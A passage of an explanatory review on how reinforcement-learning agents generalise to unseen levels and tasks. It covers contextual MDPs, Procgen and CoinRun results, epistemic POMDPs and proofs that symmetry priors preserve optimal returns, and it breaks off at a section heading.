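# Generalisation of reinforcement-learning agents to unseen tasks, and whether built-in symmetry helps

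## What does it mean for an agent to generalise, and what is a symmetry?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Agents have learned to play Atari games and StarCraft II, drive simulated racing cars and control the magnetic fields around a fusion plasma. Biedenkapp (2026) lists these successes in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, but adds that they typically cannot transfer to a setting even slightly different from the one the agent trained in. Generalisation is the ability to perform well in situations that training did not include.

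One proposed remedy is to use symmetry. When a maze is rotated, the agent sees a new image, but the old route still works if it is rotated too. An engineer can build this fact into the agent's neural network, so that what the agent learns in one maze applies immediately to rotated copies of it. Such a built-in constraint is called a symmetry prior. The idea is attractive because it seems to improve results on new levels without changing results on old ones. Testing whether it does requires exact definitions of generalisation and symmetry.

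### States, rewards and returns

At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a next state. The standard model of this process is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it with five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In many problems the agent receives only a partial observation of the state, such as a camera image.

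A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward.

In a small maze, for example, the agent starts at S and has to reach G. It can move up, down, left or right, but it cannot enter the cells marked #.

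```
original maze        turned 90° clockwise
   . . G                  S . .
   . # .                  # # .
   S # .                  . . G
```

Suppose the reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for every other move, with γ = 0.9. In the original maze the shortest route is up, up, right, right. The reward arrives on the fourth move and is discounted three times, so the value of the start is 0.9³ = 0.729.

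### From one level to many

An agent could earn that 0.729 every time by memorising four moves, and testing it in the same maze would never reveal the memorisation. Much of the field tested agents this way for years. Kirk and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks such as Atari evaluate a policy in the exact environment it was trained in, whereas separate test data is standard in the rest of machine learning. Policies with excellent scores then failed on slightly changed levels, or even just on random seeds not used in training.

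Researchers model a collection of levels as a contextual MDP, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015. In the version that Kirk and colleagues adopt, the state combines an underlying state, such as the agent's position, with a context, which the environment picks at the start of an episode and keeps fixed until the episode ends. The context can affect where the agent starts, how the world responds, what earns reward and what the agent observes, but not the set of actions. For the maze, the context is the map, with its walls, start and goal. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates, the context is the random seed that produces a level. The agent can observe the context in some cases but not in others.

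Generalisation is now a matter of two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. The agent learns by interacting with the training contexts only. Zero-shot transfer is its performance in the test contexts with no further training there. If J(π, C) stands for the average return of policy π over the contexts in C, then the generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

An agent that averages 9 on its training levels and 5 on the test levels has a generalisation gap of 4. A small gap can be misleading. A random policy has a gap near zero because it scores about equally badly everywhere, and a mediocre agent will appear to generalise perfectly if the test levels are easier than the training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap only as a supplement to test return.

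"No further training" also needs a definition. Kirk and colleagues count the return within a single episode, but they let the policy remember what has happened in that episode. An agent with a memory may therefore discover that the floor is slippery and adjust its steps, and the result still counts as zero-shot. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, instead class learning from the history of the interaction as adaptation, even when the network's weights never change. Kirk and colleagues' rule is easier to enforce, because it requires only that the agent gets no training on the test contexts and no second attempt. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent over many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from its rewards. It does not count as zero-shot under this rule when the score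 covers several attempts at the new task, as in the measure that *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

### Three different tests

Papers report "generalisation" after tests that differ a good deal in difficulty.

The mildest form of generalisation is to new levels from the training distribution. In the usual Procgen protocol, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 randomly chosen levels, and its return is then measured over the full range of levels the generator can produce. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, likewise sample training and test contexts from one distribution, without overlap between the two sets. A good score shows that the agent has not simply memorised its training levels, but it gives little information about kinds of levels that the generator seldom or never makes.

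An out-of-distribution test takes its levels from a different distribution than training does. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses familiar values in an unfamiliar combination. A test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range, and they see no reason to expect a standard method to do the right thing there. The method would need some prior knowledge, and they name strong built-in assumptions about the problem as one source.

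Other tests change the goals, rewards or controls. For example, entering G might now cost a point, or the button for "up" might now move the agent left. The agent cannot learn of such a change from practice in the old mazes. Biedenkapp gives a simple example in which the context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward only when the two differ. If the policy cannot see the context, any action that is right in one context is wrong in the other, and no amount of training will help. The policy must either observe the context directly, find it out by trying things during the test, or be given the new reward function by the experimenter. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) studies the last arrangement, in which the agent must behave well under an unfamiliar reward function without fine-tuning or planning. "Zero-shot"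 in this sense differs from a Procgen agent's first attempt at a new level of a game whose rules it has practised.

The categories can overlap. If an agent receives its goal as an input and has trained on thousands of goals, a new goal can still belong to a familiar distribution. Wibowo and colleagues point out that "out-of-distribution" describes how test conditions relate to training conditions without specifying what has changed. They list five things that can change: the starting state, the observation, how the policy's choices become executed actions, the dynamics and the reward. In the published benchmarks and small grid-world experiments they examine, the ranking of methods depends on which of these changes, and no method ranks first in every case. How well a method handles new maze layouts is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle swapped controls.

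Benchmarks also vary the reward less often than they vary states or observations. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogue, 42 vary the states, for instance through new layouts, 29 vary what the agent observes, and 20 vary the reward. None varies the reward alone.

An agent can generalise only if the test contexts have something in common with the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct collections of levels in which transfer is impossible without strong knowledge of the new levels, so every successful method relies on an assumption about what the levels share. A symmetry is an unusually exact assumption of this kind.

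### Groups, actions and orbits

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the relevant features of a thing unchanged. The symmetries of a thing form a group. A set of transformations is a group if it meets four conditions: performing one after another always gives a transformation in the set, the bracketing of a longer sequence makes no difference, the set includes doing nothing, and every transformation has one in the set that undoes it. For example, the turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group called C₄, in which the turn by 270 degrees undoes the turn by 90 degrees.

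The group is abstract, and a group action specifies what each transformation does to a particular kind of object. Acting with h and then with g must have the same effect as acting with their combination gh. Let g be the clockwise quarter turn. Acting on positions, it takes the bottom-left cell to the top-left cell. Acting on moves, it takes up to right, right to down, down to left and left to up. Applying it twice takes up to down, as a half turn should.

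The orbit of an object is everything that the group can turn it into. The small maze has an orbit of four mazes, one for each corner in which the start can lie. Orbits can be smaller than the group. If a maze has its goal in the centre, no marked start, and two blocked cells on opposite sides of the goal, a half turn leaves it unchanged, so its orbit contains only two mazes. In general, the size of the orbit equals the size of the group divided by the number of transformations that leave the object unchanged. For this maze, that gives 4 / 2 = 2. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* to work out how far symmetry shrinks a learning problem.

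The orbit depends on which group one picks. The mirror image of the original maze, in which the route runs right, right, up, up, is not in the orbit under rotations, because no rotation produces it. Adding reflections gives a group of eight transformations, and the orbit then includes the mirror image.

### Invariant values, equivariant policies

Two properties of functions carry most of the theory. A function f is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output alone:

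f(gx) = f(x).

It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly:

f(gx) = g f(x).

The length of the shortest route through a maze is invariant under turning, while the direction of the first step is equivariant. The best first move is up in the original maze and right in the turned maze, because g maps up to right. The value of the start is 0.729 in both mazes. So for this problem the value function should be invariant and the policy equivariant.

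What licenses the "should" is a property of the environment. An MDP is group-invariant if transforming states and actions together changes neither the transitions nor the rewards:

T(gs′ | gs, ga) = T(s′ | s, a) and R(gs, ga) = R(s, a).

The maze meets this condition. Moving up from the original start leads to the middle-left cell. Moving right from the turned start leads to the top-middle cell, which is where g sends the middle-left cell. A draught that always pushed the agent left, whichever way the maze was turned, would break the condition. When the condition holds, the optimal value function is invariant and at least one optimal policy is equivariant. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to agents that cannot see the whole state.

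Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions*, stress that the symmetry of path planning holds between a map and its rotated copy, but generally not within a single map with walls. In the top-middle cell of the original maze, for example, the best move is right, into the goal. If we rotate the agent's position but not the map, the agent is in the middle-right cell and the rotated move is down, which leads away from the goal. The map has to rotate too. In a contextual MDP, this means that g acts on the context as well as on the underlying state. An orbit can therefore contain both training and test levels, which is why symmetry is relevant to transfer.

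Whether a policy should be invariant or equivariant also depends on how the group acts on the actions. Weltevrede and colleagues use a simulated arm with two joints, whose shoulder is on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. The actions are torques at the shoulder and elbow. If the whole scene turns, the same torques still bring the hand to the centre, so the policy should be invariant, whereas the maze policy was equivariant. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group does not change the outputs. Weltevrede and colleagues train the agent with the shoulder at four points, 90 degrees apart, and test it at every angle around the circle.

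Nothing in an ordinary network's design makes it treat a maze and a rotated copy of that maze alike. It receives them as two different grids of numbers and may have to learn the same behaviour separately for each. A symmetry prior builds the relation between the two outputs into the network before training begins. Data augmentation, the main alternative, trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data so that it can learn this relation.

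A task in the same orbit as a training task can appear in any of the three tests. If a designer generates training mazes in all four orientations, a rotated copy of a training maze is a new level from the same distribution, but if the agent always starts in the bottom-left corner during training, the same copy is out-of-distribution. The 24 ways of relabelling the four movement buttons form another group, so a change of controls can also stay within an orbit. A maze with different corridors is usually in a different orbit, and symmetry alone does not determine what the agent should do there.

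### The claim in measurable terms

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) makes a version of the claim for world models, which are networks that predict what the environment will do next. Wang trained models on a limited range of orientations and compared their prediction error on the worst unseen orientation with their error on the familiar ones. The ratio was 1.00 for the equivariant model and, in a two-dimensional task, about 13 for an ordinary network trained without rotated data. The equivariant model had no advantage on the familiar orientations. Its error was uniform across orientations but not always small. In three dimensions it was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing changes.

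For agents the quantity of interest is return. Take two agents with the same learning algorithm, the same training contexts and the same number of steps, one with the symmetry prior (π_sym) and one without it (π_plain), and compute two differences:

Δ_test = J(π_sym, C_test) − J(π_plain, C_test)

Δ_train = J(π_sym, C_train) − J(π_plain, C_train)

A symmetric agent reduces the generalisation gap by Δ_test − Δ_train, where each Δ is its average score minus the plain agent's. The gap alone therefore can't show whether symmetry helps. Suppose the plain agent averages 9 in training and 5 in the test. A symmetric agent that averages 9 and 8 has closed most of the gap without losing any training score. One that averages 6 and 5 has an equally small gap, but it scores three points lower in training and no higher in the test. One that averages 10 and 6 scores one point higher on both, so its gap stays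 at 4. It is better at the game in general but transfers no better than the plain agent.

Whether there is "no difference in training return" depends on when researchers measure it. They may compare the final return, the return after a fixed number of steps, or the number of steps needed to reach a threshold, and these comparisons can give different answers. Mazouz and colleagues prove that exploiting a symmetry lowers their bounds on the number of episodes an agent needs to reach near-optimal return. If practice follows the bounds, a symmetric agent would have a higher training return than the other agent early on and the same return at the end. Failing to find a difference is also not enough to show that the returns are equal, since they vary widely between training runs. Subject to these caveats, the claim is that Δ_test > 0 while Δ_train = 0.

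## How well do agents without built-in symmetry handle unseen levels and tasks?

A symmetry prior can help only where agents without one fall short, so Δ_test would have little room to be positive if those agents already scored as well on new levels as on old ones. Most agents that play from images already have some symmetry built in, though. They use a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position on the screen, so it responds in roughly the same way to an object and to a shifted copy of it, but not to a rotated copy.

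### How many training levels close the gap?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure how well agents handle unseen levels. A character starts at the left end of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the right end, without touching an obstacle on the way. A program generates each level from a seed, so the researchers could set exactly how many levels an agent trained on. They trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an effectively unlimited supply. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that improves the policy in small steps from the agent's own play, and compared a simple three-layer network with a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

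| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solves nearly all of them but fails a third of new ones. With the deeper network, the gap between success rates on training and new levels falls below two percentage points at 4,000 training levels and nearly disappears at 16,000.

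At 500 levels, replacing the simple network with IMPALA adds about ten points on test levels and one on training levels. This is almost exactly the pattern people hope for from a symmetry prior, although the change has nothing to do with rotation. The training gain is small partly because an agent that already solves 98% of its training levels has little room to improve. With unlimited levels, where memorising is useless, IMPALA leads in training too, by seven points. Equal training scores on a small set of levels may therefore show only that the set was easy to memorise.

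Agents need far more training levels to generalise to new mazes. In a second game, Cobbe and colleagues generated random mazes up to 25 cells wide and let the agent see only the 9 × 9 patch around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agent solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 8,000 training mazes, it solved 83% of new ones. The gap between training and new mazes closed with between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes, when the agent solved about 99% of both.

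These figures allow a rough estimate of how much built-in symmetry might help here. A square has eight rotations and reflections, so 1,000 mazes become at most 8,000. If the agent learned as much from these copies as from new mazes, which is a generous assumption, its test score would rise from 68% to about 83%. This estimate counts symmetry only as extra data, and a symmetric network may gain in other ways too. Still, it suggests that much of the shortfall in this game is unrelated to orientation.

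*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to the 16 games of Procgen. It trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen ones.

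In many of the games, the training score rose once the set of levels passed a certain size. In supervised learning, it usually falls as the training set grows, because more examples are harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on some levels that help it with others. On a large and varied set of levels, the training score therefore depends partly on generalising from one training level to another, so a symmetry prior that improves generalisation should raise it too. This complicates the claim that such a prior doesn't affect training performance.

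### The same games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually report Procgen results on a normalised scale,

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R is the average return and the two constants for each game roughly mark the lowest and highest achievable scores. In the usual 200-level protocol, on the easy setting, PPO with the IMPALA network averages 0.33 on unseen levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) raises this to 0.40 with an algorithm that learns the value of each action and usually takes the best one. The median over games rises only from 0.38 to 0.40, so a minority of games accounts for much of the gain.

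Changes to the network have brought larger improvements. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave the agent several consecutive frames at once, used filters that span time as well as space, and added more filters per layer. This reduced the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a reference score, from 0.58 to 0.36. *Impoola* (2025) reports a 17% higher test score than IMPALA with 35% fewer parameters, from a network that averages each feature over the whole image before choosing an action. Averaging makes the output less sensitive to where a feature appears, so it is arguably a mild symmetry prior. The two networks differed only slightly in training on the easy setting, but on the hard setting Impoola's network was ahead in training as well.

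These works use different protocols and summary statistics, so their results cannot be ranked against each other. In all of them, the agents still miss a good deal of the available score.

A positive test score does not always mean that anything has transferred. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured how well uniformly random play does on the same levels as trained agents. In heist, a game of keys and locks that pays 10 for a completed level and 0 otherwise, PPO agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels after 25 million steps, against 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels they averaged 3.00, against 3.15 for random play. The agents had clearly learned something about their training levels, but their results on unseen levels were indistinguishable from chance, which the gap of 3.94 between their two scores does not show. In several other games,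 agents beat random play but still scored near the bottom of the normalised scale.

Keshari also found that the result can depend on how the evaluator chooses actions from the policy. A PPO policy assigns a probability to each action, and the evaluator can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In miner, the same networks, trained for 8 million steps, averaged 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. In fruitbot, taking the most likely action did better. Of the eleven Procgen codebases that tested policies on held-out levels, nine sampled actions without explicitly choosing to at evaluation. A comparison between a symmetric and an ordinary agent therefore needs to use the same action rule for both, and preferably include a random baseline.

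### Why the best policy in training can fail elsewhere

Memorisation is the simplest cause. An agent can memorise a sequence of moves, as in the small maze, or what to do when it sees a particular background. Cobbe and colleagues trained Procgen agents on levels in a fixed order. Each episode began at level one, and the agent moved on to the next level only when it succeeded. In most games the agents became competent over the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

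*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler cause of poor generalisation, which can affect an agent even when new levels come from the training distribution. In its example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so looking through windows only lowers its return, and the robot learns to stop. In a new zoo, however, map reading works better only if the robot reads more than 95% of new maps correctly.

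The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read a new one. It therefore has to act as if the otters were hidden. A problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one an epistemic POMDP because the agent is limited by what it knows rather than by what it can see.

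Its construction is as follows. Take every MDP that is consistent with what the agent saw in training, and weight each by its probability given that evidence. At the start of an episode, draw one MDP according to these weights and do not tell the agent which it is. The agent then acts in that MDP until the episode ends. If D stands for the training evidence and J_M(π) for the return of policy π in the MDP M, the average return in the epistemic POMDP is

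J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ].

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the expected test return if the probabilities assumed before training match how the true environment is drawn. The best policy for new levels is then the best policy for a partially observed problem. Such a policy generally needs memory, and without it may need to choose some actions at random. A fully observed MDP always has an optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness.

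A small example with two doors shows the drawback. A picture on the wall indicates which door leads to the goal. Opening the wrong door loses the agent one point and changes nothing else, opening the correct one ends the episode, and the agent has 20 tries. It has memorised every training picture. For one new picture, its training leaves a 0.64 probability that the left door is correct and a 0.36 probability that the right door is.

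An agent that always opens the more likely door loses nothing if it has read the picture correctly. If it has misread the picture, which happens with probability 0.36, it makes the same mistake 20 times and gets a return of −20. Its expected return is therefore 0.36 × (−20) = −7.2.

An agent that remembers its failure tries the other door next. It makes at most one mistake, so its expected return is 0.36 × (−1) = −0.36.

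An agent without memory that opens the left door with probability q on every try makes (1 − q)/q mistakes on average if the left door is correct and q/(1 − q) if it is not. This ignores the 20-try limit, which rarely matters here. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so q = 0.8/1.4 = 4/7. The expected number of mistakes is 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 1.33 ≈ 0.96, so the return is about −0.96.

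| Rule | Return on training pictures | Expected return on the new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the likelier door | 0 | −7.2 |
| Open the likelier door, then the other | 0 | −0.36 |
| Choose at random by the square-root rule | 0 | −0.96 |

All three rules score a perfect 0 in training because the agent is certain there and never needs a second try, so the training return can't be used to tell them apart. A standard algorithm that looks for one best action per picture ends up with the rule that does worst on the new picture. All three rules also count as zero-shot under Kirk and colleagues' definition, since the agent corrects itself within a single episode.

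In the experiment behind this example, Ghosh and colleagues used deep Q-learning to train an agent on 10,000 photographs of clothing. The agent had to keep guessing a picture's label until it was right. On test pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. Versions that switched to random guessing, or that ruled out labels already tried, performed equally well in training and better on the test pictures.

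Suppose a symmetry prior improved the agent's accuracy on new pictures from 64% to 90%. The stubborn rule would then return −2 instead of −7.2, which is still far worse than what the agent with a memory achieves at 64%. This is why Ghosh and colleagues argue that better representations and built-in assumptions cannot fully solve the problem. The exception is an exact rotated copy of a training picture, in an environment where the rotation determines the answer, because a symmetric agent has no uncertainty left about that picture.

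A policy that is optimal in nearly every world that fits the evidence can still do badly on average. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with an example like this one. Pressing a switch earns 1 point per step in 99% of those worlds and loses 199 points per step in the remaining 1%. Always pressing it is optimal with probability 0.99, but it loses one point per step on average. An agent that presses it at random half the time loses only half a point per step.

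To improve generalisation, LEEP trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy can still choose any action that at least one of the four favours. On unseen Procgen levels, LEEP beat PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball, and matched it in bigfish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also improved on PPO, though by less, so part of the benefit comes from averaging over several agents.

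*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) studies imitation learning, in which an agent copies a demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator normally knows everything about the task and goes straight to the goal, but in this study some demonstrators lacked part of the information and had to explore. Agents trained on either kind of demonstration, on 200 levels of maze and heist, approached the maximum score on those levels. On new levels, the agents that copied exploratory behaviour kept improving as training continued, while the scores of the others slipped. Both groups trained on the same levels and reached similar training scores, so the difference in transfer came from the behaviour they copied.

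Random behaviour sometimes brings a similar benefit with fewer resources. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training, or rewarding it for keeping its policy random, improved test performance more than any standard regularisation method they tried. Keshari's result in miner may have a related explanation, since an agent that always takes its most likely action can repeat a failing route indefinitely. However, Ghosh and colleagues construct problems in which randomness fails badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation.

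### Learning from recorded play

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play, without interacting with the environment during training. This is attractive in medicine or driving, where trial and error is dangerous. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded one million steps of play by fully trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They trained six kinds of offline learner on the recordings and tested them on 100 new levels.

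The table shows three of these. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the recorded action. A decision transformer also predicts actions, but from a sequence of past events and the return it should aim for. Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of actions and assigns low values to those that the recordings do not support. Each cell gives the average return on training levels, then on test levels.

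| Game | Behavioural cloning | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.36 → 7.85 | 11.42 → 1.47 | 6.98 → 2.21 |
| Heist | 7.78 → 2.42 | 7.32 → 1.78 | 3.74 → 0.44 |
| Maze | 9.00 → 4.46 | 8.74 → 3.88 | 7.34 → 3.04 |
| Bossfight | 7.16 → 5.87 | 1.01 → 0.52 | 8.57 → 8.13 |
| Starpilot | 20.91 → 17.69 | 14.39 → 10.72 | 26.36 → 22.42 |

In miner, cloning and the decision transformer score about the same on training levels, but cloning scores five times as much on new ones. In heist, all three methods score below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play, although this comparison is only approximate because the two works evaluated their agents differently. Cloning had the best aggregate score over all 16 games on both training and test levels, but it did not have an advantage in bossfight and starpilot. Every offline method did worse than PPO agents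 that learned by playing.

When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same level, all of them did well in most games, and the value-based methods matched or beat cloning when the recordings were of mediocre play. The methods struggled when they were trained on recordings from many levels and tested on new ones. When the recordings from many levels mixed expert and mediocre play, cloning was again ahead overall.

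Increasing the recordings of the same 200 levels from one million to ten million steps raised the training and test scores slightly and left the gap between them about the same. When the researchers kept the total at one million steps but drew them from more levels, up to 100,000, the test score rose substantially while the training score changed little. The number of different levels mattered much more than the number of recorded steps, as it had for agents in CoinRun that learned by playing.

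Agents can face unfamiliar states even without new levels. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) finds that offline learners often choose good actions in the states their data cover. Their performance depends mainly on how they act at test time, when their own small errors lead them to states outside the data.

### What broad training achieves

Training on more versions of a task can help an agent handle unseen ones, even on a small scale. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO on a single fixed version of simulated control tasks, and the agent's reward on other versions stayed low however well it did in training. Adding more versions to the training set improved the results.

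XLand, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, tests a far wider kind of transfer than new levels of a familiar game. A program generates three-dimensional worlds and the games to play in them, and the agent receives its current goal as an input. After training on a vast number of these tasks, the agent earned at least some reward in every evaluation task that a human could solve, though this is a weaker standard than solving the task. It also played hide and seek and capture the flag reasonably well without having trained on them. Kinetix, from 2024, used tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics tasks with motors, joints and thrusters. The agent trained on them could solve some unfamiliar tasks designed by people at the first attempt. With further practice on a difficult task, it also did better than an agent that started from scratch. Neither project relied on built-in rotation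 or reflection symmetry.

In these projects, the new tasks are still built from the same components as the training tasks. Moving to a different game is harder, and agents usually need some information about it. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recordings from 12 Procgen games and tested it on the other four. The transformer received a few demonstrations of the new game as input, with no change to its weights, and its score rose with the number of demonstrations. Because it needs demonstrations of successful play, this test does not measure how well an agent does on its first attempt at an unknown game.

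ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark for first attempts at unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small turn-based games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and has a few keys, an undo action and, in some games, a click. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so practising on the public ones should help little. They also limited the knowledge a game can require to basics such as objects, simple physics and geometry, which explicitly includes symmetries and rotations.

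The score depends on how economically the player learns. If a strong human tester needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human on a level earns 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the total and the last contributes a third. An agent that finishes only the first level, taking twice as many actions as the human, therefore scores 0.25 × 1/15, or about 1.7%.

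At least two of the ten people who tried each game in the benchmark solved it completely. At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are a starting point rather than a measure of current AI. All four were general-purpose language models that received the grid and replied with an action, not reinforcement-learning policies trained on games of this type. The official leaderboard excludes systems specially prepared for such games, because the Foundation wants to measure how general systems handle tasks their developers did not prepare them for.

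The models may have been able to read the grid and operate the controls despite their launch scores. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a trial in which researchers studied three of the public games, then wrote a harness, a program around the model that supplies tools and strategies. In a variant of one other game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

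## What does a symmetric policy guarantee on an unseen task?

If the environment is symmetric and the policy is equivariant, the agent earns exactly the same return on a transformed copy of a training level as on the original. That return is low if the agent did poorly on the original. The proof is short, but it relies on several conditions that are easy to overlook. For most other new levels, researchers can find out how well an agent will do only by testing it.

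### Why a symmetric policy can be optimal

The proof starts from the two conditions that define a group-invariant MDP. For every transformation g in the group,

R(s, a) = R(gs, ga) and T(gs′ | gs, ga) = T(s′ | s, a).

Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, derive from them what the best behaviour looks like. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this return into the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever comes next:

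Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′).

Now fix one transformation g and write the same equation for the transformed pair (gs, ga). Because g is reversible, it only shuffles the states and the actions. A sum over all gs′ therefore has the same terms as a sum over all s′, and the maximum over all ga′ equals the maximum over all a′. This gives

Q*(gs, ga) = R(gs, ga) + γ Σ_s′ T(gs′ | gs, ga) max_a′ Q*(gs′, ga′).

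The symmetry conditions let us drop g from the reward and the transition probability:

Q*(gs, ga) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(gs′, ga′).

If we write Q̄(s, a) for Q*(gs, ga), this is the Bellman equation again, with Q̄ where Q* used to be. The equation has only one solution, because if the largest difference between two solutions were d, the discount would limit it to γd, which forces d to be zero. So Q̄ and Q* are the same function, and

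Q*(gs, ga) = Q*(s, a).

We can check this in the small maze, where moving up from the start is worth 0.729 and moving right runs into a wall. If a blocked move leaves the agent in place, moving right wastes one step and is worth 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656. In the maze turned clockwise, moving right from the start is worth 0.729 and moving down is worth 0.656.

The value of a state is the value of its best action, so it is invariant too. The best actions in gs are the best actions in s, transformed by g. However, an optimal policy need not be equivariant, because several actions can tie for best. In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Reflection reverses the pole's angle and all the velocities, and swaps the two pushes. A perfectly upright, motionless pole is its own mirror image. An agent that always pushes left there may well be acting optimally, but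 its behaviour is not symmetric, because the reflected policy would push right.

The theorem in *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is therefore that at least one optimal policy is equivariant. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning for Clifford Quantum Circuit Synthesis* (2026) constructs one for finite problems by giving every best action the same probability. This policy is optimal because it picks only best actions, and it is equivariant because transforming the state transforms the set of best actions in the same way. For the upright pole, it pushes left half the time and right half the time.

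Restricting the search to equivariant policies therefore does not exclude the best achievable return, provided the symmetry is real. But a learning algorithm may still fail to find a good equivariant policy, and a particular equivariant network may be unable to represent one. Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* that the guarantee of reaching a symmetric optimum assumes no approximation error, although practical algorithms do make such errors.

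### Solving a smaller problem and lifting the answer

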